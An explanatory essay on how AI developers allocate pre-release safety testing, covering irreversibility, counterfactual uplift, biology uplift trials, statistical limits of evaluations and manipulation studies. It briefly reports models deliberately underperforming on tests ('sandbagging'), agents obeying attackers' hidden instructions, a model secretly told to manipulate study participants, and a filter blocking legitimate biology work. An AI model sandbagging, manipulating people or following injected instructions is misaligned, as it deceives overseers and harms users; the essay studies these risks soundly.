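The developer may learn nothing from a year of waiting. Fisher and Hanemann accept that if people can learn about an irreversible project only by starting it, the case for starting is stronger. In their example, a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil lies off the Californian coast. They contrast this with the value of preserving wild plants, which biologists can study for medicinal uses without anyone clearing the land. In the two-year example, if tests reveal nothing, waiting is worth 4, while even an irreversible release is worth 8.

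Requests for help with a pathogen resemble the plants, because experts can measure much of what a model would contribute without releasing it. Conversations with distressed teenagers are more like the oil, because it is hard to know how a fifteen-year-old will respond to weeks of talking with a chatbot until it happens. This difference gives developers a better reason than severity does to test the two at different times. But it is only a partial reason. Common Sense Media found many failures by sending prompts from test accounts, which a developer could have done before release.

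Fisher and Hanemann also point out that it matters how much of a project one must undertake to get the information. An oil company can drill a few wells before it builds a platform, but a developer cannot share weights with a few people and be confident that they won't spread further. The developer can instead run the model on its own computers for a year before publishing the weights, which in the example captures the full 13 if both forms of release are equally useful. However, a year of hosted use would not show what people do with a model once they can remove its refusals.

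### Leaving harms to monitoring and repair

"Observe and mitigate", as Google DeepMind's researchers call the usual method, has real advantages for harms that stop when the developer acts. Use shows how often a problem occurs, which a set of test prompts cannot. The developer spends effort only on problems that turn up, and a repair to a hosted model reaches every user at once. The cost is the harm done in the meantime:

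cases before repair = cases per month × (months to notice + months to repair)

The invented chatbot contributes to 40 suicides a year. If the developer notices and repairs the cause within three months, ten people die first, and if it takes two years, 80 do. Repair is still worthwhile even though each death is final, because it saves everyone who would have died later. But a test before release that found the same fault could also have saved up to as many people as died before the repair. The possibility of fixing the fault later is therefore a reason to compare the cost of the test with the number of early deaths, but it doesn't justify skipping the test.

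The early victims are also harmed while other people benefit from what is learned. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, warns that the burden of keeping options open may fall on those least able to bear it. The burden of learning from release falls the same way when the first people hurt are distressed teenagers.

The formula underestimates the harm from intimate images. Repairing an image generator stops it from making new intimate pictures of real people, but the existing pictures keep circulating, and each new viewer can add to the harm. If a developer takes a year to act, a year's worth of images will keep hurting people after the repair.

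Repair also requires someone to notice the harm and then act. In the two-year example, let r be the chance that a developer with a faulty model withdraws it after the first year. Releasing is worth 8 + 5r, so it is better than waiting only if r is above 20%. This threshold is low mainly because the model is worth having in the first year even with the risk. If nobody notices the fault for two years, r is zero, and releasing a model that the developer could withdraw is worth no more than publishing its weights.

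The missing alerts to parents and the June alarm that did not stop OpenAI's evaluation are both reasons to doubt that r is close to one. Withdrawing a popular product is also harder than stopping a test. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, on construction projects that go ahead without a proper environmental review. Breyer thought part of the harm came from the psychology of decision-makers, who are reluctant to tear down what they have built. A company with millions of users and a revenue target has at least as much reason to keep its product on the market.

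Some harms appear too late for monitoring to help much. If a user becomes dependent on a chatbot over a year, each conversation may look safe on its own, and the developer may never learn what happened to someone who stopped writing. Many small social changes also happen slowly. Tests before release may miss these harms too. If they do, waiting is worth only 4, and the developer gains more by raising r. In the example, each extra ten percentage points of r is worth 0.5. Following a group of users for a year, with their consent, might therefore be a better use of evaluation effort than testing another set of prompts.

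Harm can also happen too fast for anyone to fix the model in time, and the European Code of Practice lists speed separately from difficulty of reversal. Malware that wipes thousands of computers in an hour does its damage before the model can be fixed, even if every victim has a backup.

### Sunstein's precautionary principle

Sunstein bases his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on the economists' result. When regulators face an irreversible loss and are unsure how large or likely it is, they should give up something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. He mainly has climate change in mind, where greenhouse gases that build up while regulators wait for better research will stay in the atmosphere for centuries. With AI, people likewise give up the benefits of a system while its developer tests it.

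Sunstein himself raises the objection that all losses are irreversible because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but nobody wants special precautions against it. He concludes that a harm must also be serious to justify such precautions, much as an American court considering a preliminary injunction looks for harm that is both serious and irreparable. On this reading, though, irreversibility may be little more than one way for a harm to be severe.

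He therefore separates two meanings that are more informative. In the economists' meaning, an irreversible choice gives up the chance to use later information, which justifies paying a premium for flexibility. The other meaning concerns things that money cannot replace, such as a species or a wild river. People make trade-offs involving such things but don't value them the way they value cash. A death or a leaked intimate image is irreversible in this second sense, and compensation does not repair it. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) adds that outsiders may never be able to know whether a remedy is enough.

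According to Sunstein, the second meaning changes how people should think about a loss but does not imply any particular policy. This helps answer the objection that suicide deserves the same early testing as pandemics because death is always final. The finality of death is a strong reason to care about each case, and perhaps to spend more on preventing it. But whether a developer should look for the problem before or after release depends on whether the developer can still act on what it learns.

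Precaution can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein notes that cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has permanent risks, and that money spent on pollution controls cannot be recovered. Decision-makers often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and have to compare the likelihood and size of each. If a developer moves a month of testing from self-harm to biology, any additional suicides that result are as final as deaths in a pandemic. The comparison should include the quasi-option value, but that value is finite, and a large enough toll from everyday harms can outweigh it.

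Flexibility is not always worth preserving, either. Sunstein notes that people sometimes gain by limiting their own choices, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before sailing past the Sirens. OpenAI's framework similarly commits the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This limits the company's later options, but it is useful if the pressure to continue will be greatest when stopping matters most.

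### Grading actions by whether they can be undone

Several researchers tried in 2026 to measure reversibility for AI agents, which can delete files, send messages and make payments, but they define it differently. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action irreversible if no compensating action exists or if compensating would cost too much. *POLAR* (2026) scores reversibility from 0 to 1, lowering the score for whatever compensation fails to recover and assigning zero to effects outside the system.

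*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives the most exact test of whether an action can be undone. An agent can fully restore an earlier state only if a complete record of that state exists, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Published weights and leaked images fail the last condition, however good the developer's records are. Waghmare and Sufi use this test to sort 536 software tools into five classes. Of the 203 tools above the lowest class, 115 are in the highest, which includes deliberate disclosure to outsiders.

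Those labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. One source of disagreement was how much weight to give to outsiders who might notice a change. If reviewers disagree this often about software commands, they will probably disagree more about whether a society can recover from a loss of trust.

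An action that someone could undo may still go unrepaired. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks, then repeated each task with a fault in which a command succeeded but the confirmation never arrived. The agents completed 84% of the tasks normally. Where they had succeeded without the fault, they recovered from it only 47% of the time. They often failed because they sent the command again, which in a payment task charges the customer twice. The main study used two small open models, but the paper reports a similar gap for commercial ones. On the three tasks where the receiving system could recognise a repeated command, a method that labelled each command recovered every time.

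*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) includes reversibility in a seven-level severity scale for agents that follow an attacker's hidden instructions. Irreversible damage to the user's own files ranks above reversible damage, and effects on other people rank higher still. One defence reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, from 24 to 20 of 50 attempts. The number that reached the top two levels rose from one to three, though these are too few cases to prove much.

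Reversibility in that study also depended on the system the agent worked on. Adding text to a file was irreversible because the test's storage kept no old versions, and Owiredu-Ashley notes that it would be reversible on a system that kept them. A developer can make some everyday mistakes repairable by adding backups or a delay before payments go out, which may take less work than testing for every way an agent could make those mistakes. These measures would not undo the release of a pathogen or the publication of a model's weights.

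## Counterfactual uplift: what the model adds to a harm

People poisoned, defrauded and robbed each other long before chatbots existed, so some of the harm that involves a model would have happened without it. A developer that spends its extra month of testing on that part may prevent very little. Counterfactual uplift is the part that the model adds:

uplift = expected harm with the model − expected harm without the model

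For deliberate misuse, each of these two terms is itself a product:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average severity of a success

A model can change all three factors. It may lead more people to attempt harm, improve their chances of success, or help them do more damage. Uplift is negative if the model prevents more harm than it causes, for example by helping software companies fix flaws before attackers find them.

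Uplift can rank harm categories quite differently from total harm or from a model's raw capability, as these invented figures show:

| Harm category | Harmful questions the model can answer | Deaths a year without the model | Deaths a year with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 95% | 990 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chemical weapons | 90% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Biological weapons | 60% | 20 | 60 | 40 |

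Self-harm has by far the largest total, but the model adds only 10 deaths there, compared with 40 in biology. If a month of testing would remove the same share of the uplift in either category, the developer should spend that month on biology. In chemistry, the model can answer almost every question but adds nothing to the harm, perhaps because textbooks contain the same answers or because the ingredients are hard to get. A capability evaluation measures only the first column of figures. To estimate uplift, testers also have to find out what people achieve without the model.

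The ranking depends on the number of added deaths, not on the proportional increase. Here the model triples the deaths from biological weapons and raises those from self-harm by about 1%. If it raised self-harm deaths by 5%, it would add about 50 deaths and self-harm would rank first. A small proportional effect on a common harm can therefore outweigh a large one on a rare harm, and the small effect is much harder to detect.

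### Choosing a baseline

"Without the model" can mean several things. OpenAI's net-new criterion uses the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, as its baseline. Because this baseline is fixed, the comparison includes everything that language models have added since. But researchers can't run an experiment under the conditions of 2021, and the comparison attributes to the newest model harm that older ones already made possible.

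OpenAI uses baselines other than 2021 for some of its thresholds. It compares AI self-improvement with what its researchers could do in 2024. In its governance document, OpenAI defines the lowest tier for biological and chemical weapons by a model's advantage over public information and search engines, and the next tier by its advantage over the tools of 2021. Search engines now include answers written by AI, so a model's advantage over them may shrink while its advantage over the 2021 tools grows. Such a model could fit the descriptions of both tiers.

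A developer can also compare its model with rival models that people can already use. This comparison makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model protects nobody if a fraudster can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer makes the same comparison in turn, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose biological attacks would kill an average of 20 people a year without AI. Ten developers release models one after another, and each release raises the expected toll by 10%. The first adds 2 deaths a year and the tenth adds fewer than 5. If developers worry only about a release that adds at least 10, all ten pass, yet the expected toll rises from 20 to about 52. If they instead compared each model with the fixed baseline of 20, the fifth release would exceed the threshold.

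Simultaneous releases cause a similar problem. Suppose two developers release equally capable models in the same week, and either model alone would raise the toll from 20 deaths a year to 60. Each developer can correctly claim that its own model adds no deaths beyond those the other would cause, even though the two models together add 40 a year. A developer needs the fixed baseline to see how dangerous the situation has become, and the comparison with rivals to see how much of that danger it could prevent alone.

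OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* plans for the case in which a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says this could raise the risk to the world and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. If it can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in that category, on three conditions:

1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
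2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition prevents OpenAI from weakening its safeguards below the rival's, but OpenAI could still weaken them almost to that level. If its safeguards stopped 90% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stopped 20%, OpenAI could in principle lower its own rate to 25%. It might argue that this adds little overall risk because determined attackers would use the rival's model anyway. That argument is weaker for attackers who know only ChatGPT, and a third developer could then repeat it with OpenAI's lower standard as part of the baseline. The clause applies only to safeguards, so it does not allow OpenAI to skip the capability evaluations.

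### Marginal risk and open models

For open models, whose weights anyone can download, this kind of test comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They call the added harm "marginal risk". As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts, they were following a policy brief that urged people to judge open models relative to closed models or existing technology. Their framework has six steps:

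1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk, in view of those defences.
5. Assess how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

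The fifth step matters because defenders adapt, so the uplift in the month after a release may not last. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six on its own showed an increase in risk from open models, but not that the studies were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples. The first was an attacker using an open model to search software for flaws. They rated the marginal risk as low because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and they knew of no case in which an attacker had succeeded with an open model. The second was fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made these possible, but now someone could adapt an open image model to a particular person, and others could then use it without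 any special skill. Many such models ran on a phone or laptop, so nobody could recall them. Real cases had already hurt people, and Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable and hard to defend against. In this early comparison, the everyday harm had more uplift than the cyberattack.

The first rating is now out of date, at least on capability. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, a closed model from Anthropic, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software flaws in the company's own test. That number alone does not show uplift for attackers. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find and fix flaws in Firefox, and Anthropic gives the model's full cyber abilities mainly to organisations it has vetted. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep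 better access to the best tools. A company can arrange this for a closed model, but the assumption would fail if someone published the weights of an equally capable model.

The same reasoning has since spread to closed models, as OpenAI's net-new criterion and its clause on rivals show. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot cover harms that nobody has thought of.

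### A laboratory trial with novices

Kapoor and colleagues pointed to two early studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. A more direct test would be to give some beginners a language model, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do in the lab.

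Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The organisers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the best models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 had the internet with language models blocked, including the AI summaries in search results, so the baseline is closer to the internet of 2021 than to today's. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

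The main result was the share of participants who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the 6.6% rate in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

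They therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants with models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. They benefited most clearly in growing cells, where they succeeded about six days sooner. For DNA assembly, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

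How much this matters for expected harm depends on the risk without AI. Suppose a pandemic that kills two million people has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year without AI, or 100 expected deaths a year. If language models multiplied that chance by 1.42, they would add 42 deaths a year, about as many as the 40 chatbot-linked suicides in the earlier invented comparison. At the low end of the interval, the models would prevent 26 deaths a year, and at the high end they would add 162. The calculation assumes that the effect on one laboratory task carries over to a whole attack, though the trial left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. It also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, but models may increase it, because participants with models were more likely to start the tasks.

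Results from tests on a computer are very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, on eight sets of problems relevant to biological weapons. On three of the four sets that allowed the comparison, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. The two studies are compatible, because knowing the right answer is only part of what a beginner needs to keep cells alive for weeks. But a developer that relies on written tests is likely to overestimate how much its model helps a beginner do such work.

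The models in the laboratory trial date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people are getting better at using them. The trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 did not give most beginners the skills of a virologist, but it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

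### Anthropic's judgements on newer models

Developers have rarely run trials of this kind themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and an unrestricted Claude model.

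Anthropic now judges models against two thresholds for uplift towards chemical and biological weapons. The first is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. The second is whether it can replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, treated the first threshold as reached, although the company found it hard to be fully confident. The company judged that the model had not reached the second, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

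Much of the evidence comes from small exercises on paper. In one, six biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, planned how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the plans, which took the teams 16 hours, would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. This suggests a large uplift, but no team worked without the model, so the size of the uplift depends on the graders' estimate. A chemistry trial did have a control group, but with only three people.

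Five other teams planned a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquiring and producing the agent. Every plan had critical gaps. Success on paper may overstate success in the laboratory, as the contrast between Zhang's computer tasks and the laboratory trial suggests. Anthropic would learn more about its first threshold from a laboratory trial with the 2026 models than from another planning exercise.

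Anthropic has also changed the second threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that it used to cover models that could significantly help attackers develop new weapons, and now covers only models that can replace world-leading specialists. He calls this a weakening of the policy, because a model can help a great deal without replacing anyone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new weapons among its policy changes. Anthropic's own statement about well-resourced attackers suggests that Mythos 5 would arguably have crossed the threshold under the older wording. Replacing an expert is a clearer test than giving significant help, but it leaves out the uplift to teams that already have experts.

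The company's documents use other baselines too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the public could already use. In the June document, Anthropic says it does not think states are more likely to obtain Mythos 5's biological abilities than those of other models on the market. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, gives limited uplift to attackers who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

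In November, Anthropic again concluded that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached the second threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, in which 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5, but no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but wants to know what result would have changed it. He describes the trend as "The frog continues to boil." Even with a fixed threshold, risk can creep upwards if nobody has said in advance which result would cross it.

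These judgements affect what people can do with the models. According to Help Net Security, Fable 5.2, the version for the general public, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the older Opus 5. A would-be attacker whose request is blocked still gets help from Opus 5, so the filter removes only the extra help that Fable 5.2 would have given. It also slows down legitimate biologists, who far outnumber attackers.

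CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. If the company read their intentions correctly, this is evidence that people make such attempts, but not of uplift, because the scientists may have been able to do the same work without Claude.

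### Whether everyday harms can be new

Uplift seems to favour catastrophic categories because search engines already supplied much of the material for everyday harms. Someone looking for a method of self-harm or the text of a scam could find it in minutes, and still can if a chatbot refuses. Few people could ever find a patient expert to guide them through making a pathogen. This is a reasonable starting point, but AI added a great deal to one everyday harm, the fake sexual images, and the laboratory trial found at most a modest effect in the category that developers worry about most.

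The teenager who talks to ChatGPT for an hour about suicide may be another exception. A search engine can show a page about suicide, but it can't hold a conversation all night or remember last week's. Over several weeks, a user may come to rely on the chatbot and withdraw from people who would have noticed that something was wrong. People can also become dependent on online forums or on other people, so what the chatbot adds is probably the combination of constant availability, low cost and adaptation to one person.

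To find the uplift, researchers need to know what the teenager would have done without the chatbot. If the chatbot replaces a friend, it may do harm even when every reply is sensible. If it replaces a forum that encourages suicide, or if the teenager would otherwise have talked to nobody, it may help. Common Sense Media's prompts drew many bad replies, but researchers cannot tell from them whether teenagers fare worse with ChatGPT than without it. Comparing heavy users with light users does not settle this either, because loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more.

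A randomised trial could separate these explanations by varying whether a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, or suggests a break after an hour, and following users for several months. A few hundred people might be enough to detect changes in loneliness or in time spent with friends. Deaths are much harder to study. Suppose 10 in 100,000 users die by suicide each year. Under the usual statistical conventions, a one-year trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, and more than 16 million to detect a 10% rise. Among a billion users, a 10% rise would mean 10,000 more deaths a year, so an everyday harm could have a very large total uplift that no ordinary trial would find.

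Even a perfect estimate of uplift over a world without chatbots would not be enough to decide how much to test. Suppose a chatbot causes 40 suicides a year and prevents 50 others by persuading people to get help. Its uplift is −10 deaths a year, but testing could still save 20 lives a year if it led to a repair that prevented 20 of the 40 deaths and kept the benefit to the other 50 people. A more useful comparison for dividing evaluation effort is between the current model and the model as the developer could repair it.

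This comparison often makes a stronger case for testing for self-harm than the comparison with search engines does. Withholding a fact may achieve little if a teenager can look it up, but a chatbot that talks with someone for an hour can also point them towards help. ChatGPT often failed to do this in Common Sense Media's tests. The safe reply to a pathogen request is mostly a refusal, and how much harm that prevents depends on whether the person can get the same help from a rival's model.

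## What can be measured before release, and what cannot

Even a well-run trial can miss uplift when the outcome it measures is rare, so a developer needs to know what tests could reveal before spending a month on them. A harm can be measurable in two ways. It is testable if a developer can find out before release whether a model could cause or contribute to it, and countable if someone can record how often it happens after release. OpenAI's "measurable" criterion covers only testability, because it is based on capability evaluations and not on records of harm.

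Catastrophic harms tend to be easier to test for before release, while everyday harms tend to be easier to count once they occur. Experts can divide a biological attack into steps and check how well a model helps with each, but there have been no AI-assisted pandemics to count. Fraud victims report their losses, but a developer can't know before release how many people will try a scam or fall for it.

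| Harm category | What testers can learn before release | What people can count after release |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | How well the model helps with many of the steps | Almost nothing, unless there is an attack |
| Nuclear weapons | Little outside a classified setting | Almost nothing, unless there is an attack |
| Cyberattacks | Whether the model can break into copies of real systems | Breaches and insurance claims, though rarely whether a model helped |
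| Fraud | Whether the model will write a convincing scam | Reported losses |
| Self-harm | How the model replies to test prompts | Deaths, though rarely whether a chatbot contributed |
| Dependence on a chatbot | Little, because it develops over months | Little, because users seldom report it |

Cyberattacks are fairly measurable in both ways, while nuclear weapons and dependence on a chatbot are hardly measurable in either.

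### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

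p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. If ChatGPT had passed all of the roughly 4,000 prompts in Common Sense Media's study, its failure rate on such prompts could still have been as high as about 1 in 1,300.

To show that a harm occurs in fewer than one in ten million conversations, a tester would need 30 million conversations without a failure. A person who graded one conversation a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would need 250 years to grade them. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million. A language model could do the grading much faster, but if it wrongly flagged one safe conversation in 10,000, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms in 30 million conversations. If the true rate were one in ten million, those conversations would contain only about three real failures.

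At a billion conversations a day, even a harm that occurs once in 10 million conversations would occur 100 times a day. Real users would have 30 million conversations in about 43 minutes, so a harm that no test could find might show up within an hour of release, if someone recognised it.

Testers need far fewer trials if they know which kinds of conversation produce the failures. In the public collection of chatbot exchanges that Yu and colleagues used, about 500 queries per million concerned self-harm. If all the failures occur in those conversations, an overall rate of 1 in 10 million is a rate of 1 in 5,000 among conversations about self-harm. A developer could rule out anything higher with 15,000 trials without a failure, which is a feasible number to run. But the test conversations have to resemble real ones, and testers would learn little from 15,000 single prompts about how the chatbot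 responds to a teenager who has been talking to it for weeks.

Most published results don't include this kind of bound. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval, and sometimes present it as the probability of unsafe behaviour. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet's estimate for self-harm was zero unsafe answers per million queries. If the benchmark had contained 300 self-harm prompts, the upper bound would have been 1% of such prompts, or five unsafe answers per million queries overall. Claude 3 Haiku's estimate was about 11 per million, so the two models may differ by less than their estimates do.

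### Why testers use proxies

Trials can't be run for a catastrophe, and years without one are very weak evidence that the risk is low. There has been no known AI-assisted pandemic in the four years since ChatGPT appeared. With n = 4, the exact formula rules out only annual chances above 53%. Ruling out annual chances above 1 in 50,000, the figure in the earlier invented comparison, would take 150,000 years without a pandemic.

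Testers therefore measure capabilities, which can be observed far more often than catastrophes. If a model answers 60 of 100 laboratory questions correctly, its true success rate on questions of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. A hundred questions are enough because correct answers are common. OpenAI's biological evaluations use questions written by experts on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release of the agent, including how to solve problems in the laboratory. Other tests check whether the model can use tools, for example to order materials online.

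Even when a proxy is measured precisely, the developer still has to estimate from the 60% how likely somebody is to succeed in an attack. That estimate can be wrong by a large factor, as the gap between the written tests and the laboratory trial showed. OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision and recall, meaning that most alarms are correct and few dangerous models go undetected. But to calculate either figure, it would need a set of models already known to be dangerous or safe, and the expert reviews that follow the automated tests can supply only a few such cases.

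A model might also deliberately do badly in a test, which OpenAI calls "sandbagging". The 3/n bound doesn't account for this, because it assumes the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. If OpenAI can't overcome the sandbagging, its framework calls for a conservative upper estimate of what the model could really do.

### Putting effort where tests are informative

The argument for prioritizing testable harms is that a test is useful only if its result could change what the developer does. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous in some category. One test passes 90% of safe models but also 80% of dangerous ones. A pass lowers the estimate only to 9%, and a failure raises it to 18%. A second test passes 90% of safe models but only 5% of dangerous ones, so a pass lowers the estimate to 0.6% and a failure raises it to 51%. The first test probably would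 not change the developer's decision, so a month spent on it would be largely wasted even if the harm were enormous.

A recent example of an informative test comes from cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI reached that conclusion the night before it published the announcement, while the model was still unreleased.

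However, a developer that follows this rule may end up favouring harms that are easy to test. Testability depends partly on past spending. Biological evaluations are informative today because specialists spent years designing them, and another category may look untestable only because nobody has paid for similar work. If developers put no effort into that category because it lacks good tests, they will never develop any.

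For its Research Categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work towards rigorous evaluations and share summaries of its findings when feasible. For example, it cannot fully test what a model adds to a nuclear weapons programme, but it does test whether the model refuses dangerous questions about building weapons. Despite this limit on testing, it plans to put nuclear research ahead of radiological research because it expects nuclear risks to be much more severe.

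In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that needing more research to quantify a risk "doesn't make the risk go away". He wants OpenAI to define High and Critical thresholds for these categories anyway, and to treat a model as having reached one if OpenAI has good reason to suspect it has. This would mean making decisions with serious consequences on judgement alone. But OpenAI already uses similar caution in its tracked categories when it treats a model as dangerous because it can't rule the danger out, so this approach seems workable elsewhere too. Research without a threshold is also weak because a worrying result does not automatically delay anything.

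### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

The research tier helps only the categories OpenAI puts in it. Until April 2025, the company assessed before each release whether a model might persuade or manipulate people on a dangerous scale. Its new framework then removed persuasion from the tracked categories without making it a research category. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which one it failed. It added that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The company said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

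Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported reactions for Fortune to OpenAI's decision to deal with persuasion through its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people detect manipulated media, called the decision a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said it ignored context, because persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian societies. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended it, saying that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than weapons or hacking, so terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with it.

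Mowshowitz accepts that a framework for severe risks can leave out harms that people can fix once they begin. His main objection is that people whom a model has persuaded may no longer want to fix anything. He recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's earlier Critical threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. He doubts that society could cope with such a model, even with preparation. His argument is strongest for models near that threshold and weaker for the chatbots of 2025.

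According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the negotiators of the European Code of Practice disagreed over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or to give equal attention to others, such as threats to fundamental rights. Their compromise included harmful manipulation, the only one of the four specified risks that touches on fundamental rights even to a limited extent.

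OpenAI's governance document of May 2026 responds to both the European Code and Californian law, so it has a section on harmful manipulation, including influence operations and interference in elections. It describes the company's approach as "exploratory". OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm in the other three categories and sets out three tiers of capability for each, but does neither for manipulation. The document says measures such as monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than evaluations before release.

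OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring to address manipulation, even though monitoring depends on counting harms and manipulation is unusually hard to count. Monitoring can find accounts that use ChatGPT to run an influence operation, but it can't show how many readers changed their minds, because most of them will have seen the content on other platforms. People convinced by a false argument also usually don't know that anything is wrong, whereas fraud victims at least notice the missing money.

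### Testing manipulation on volunteers

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google DeepMind announced a capability threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. In April 2026, the company added lower capability levels in some categories to spot less extreme risks earlier.

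The company also published a way to test for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About two-thirds then discussed it with the model, which secretly argued for one side, while the rest read cards that leaned the same way. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could back it with part of their bonus, for example by donating to a campaign. In half of the conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other half, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

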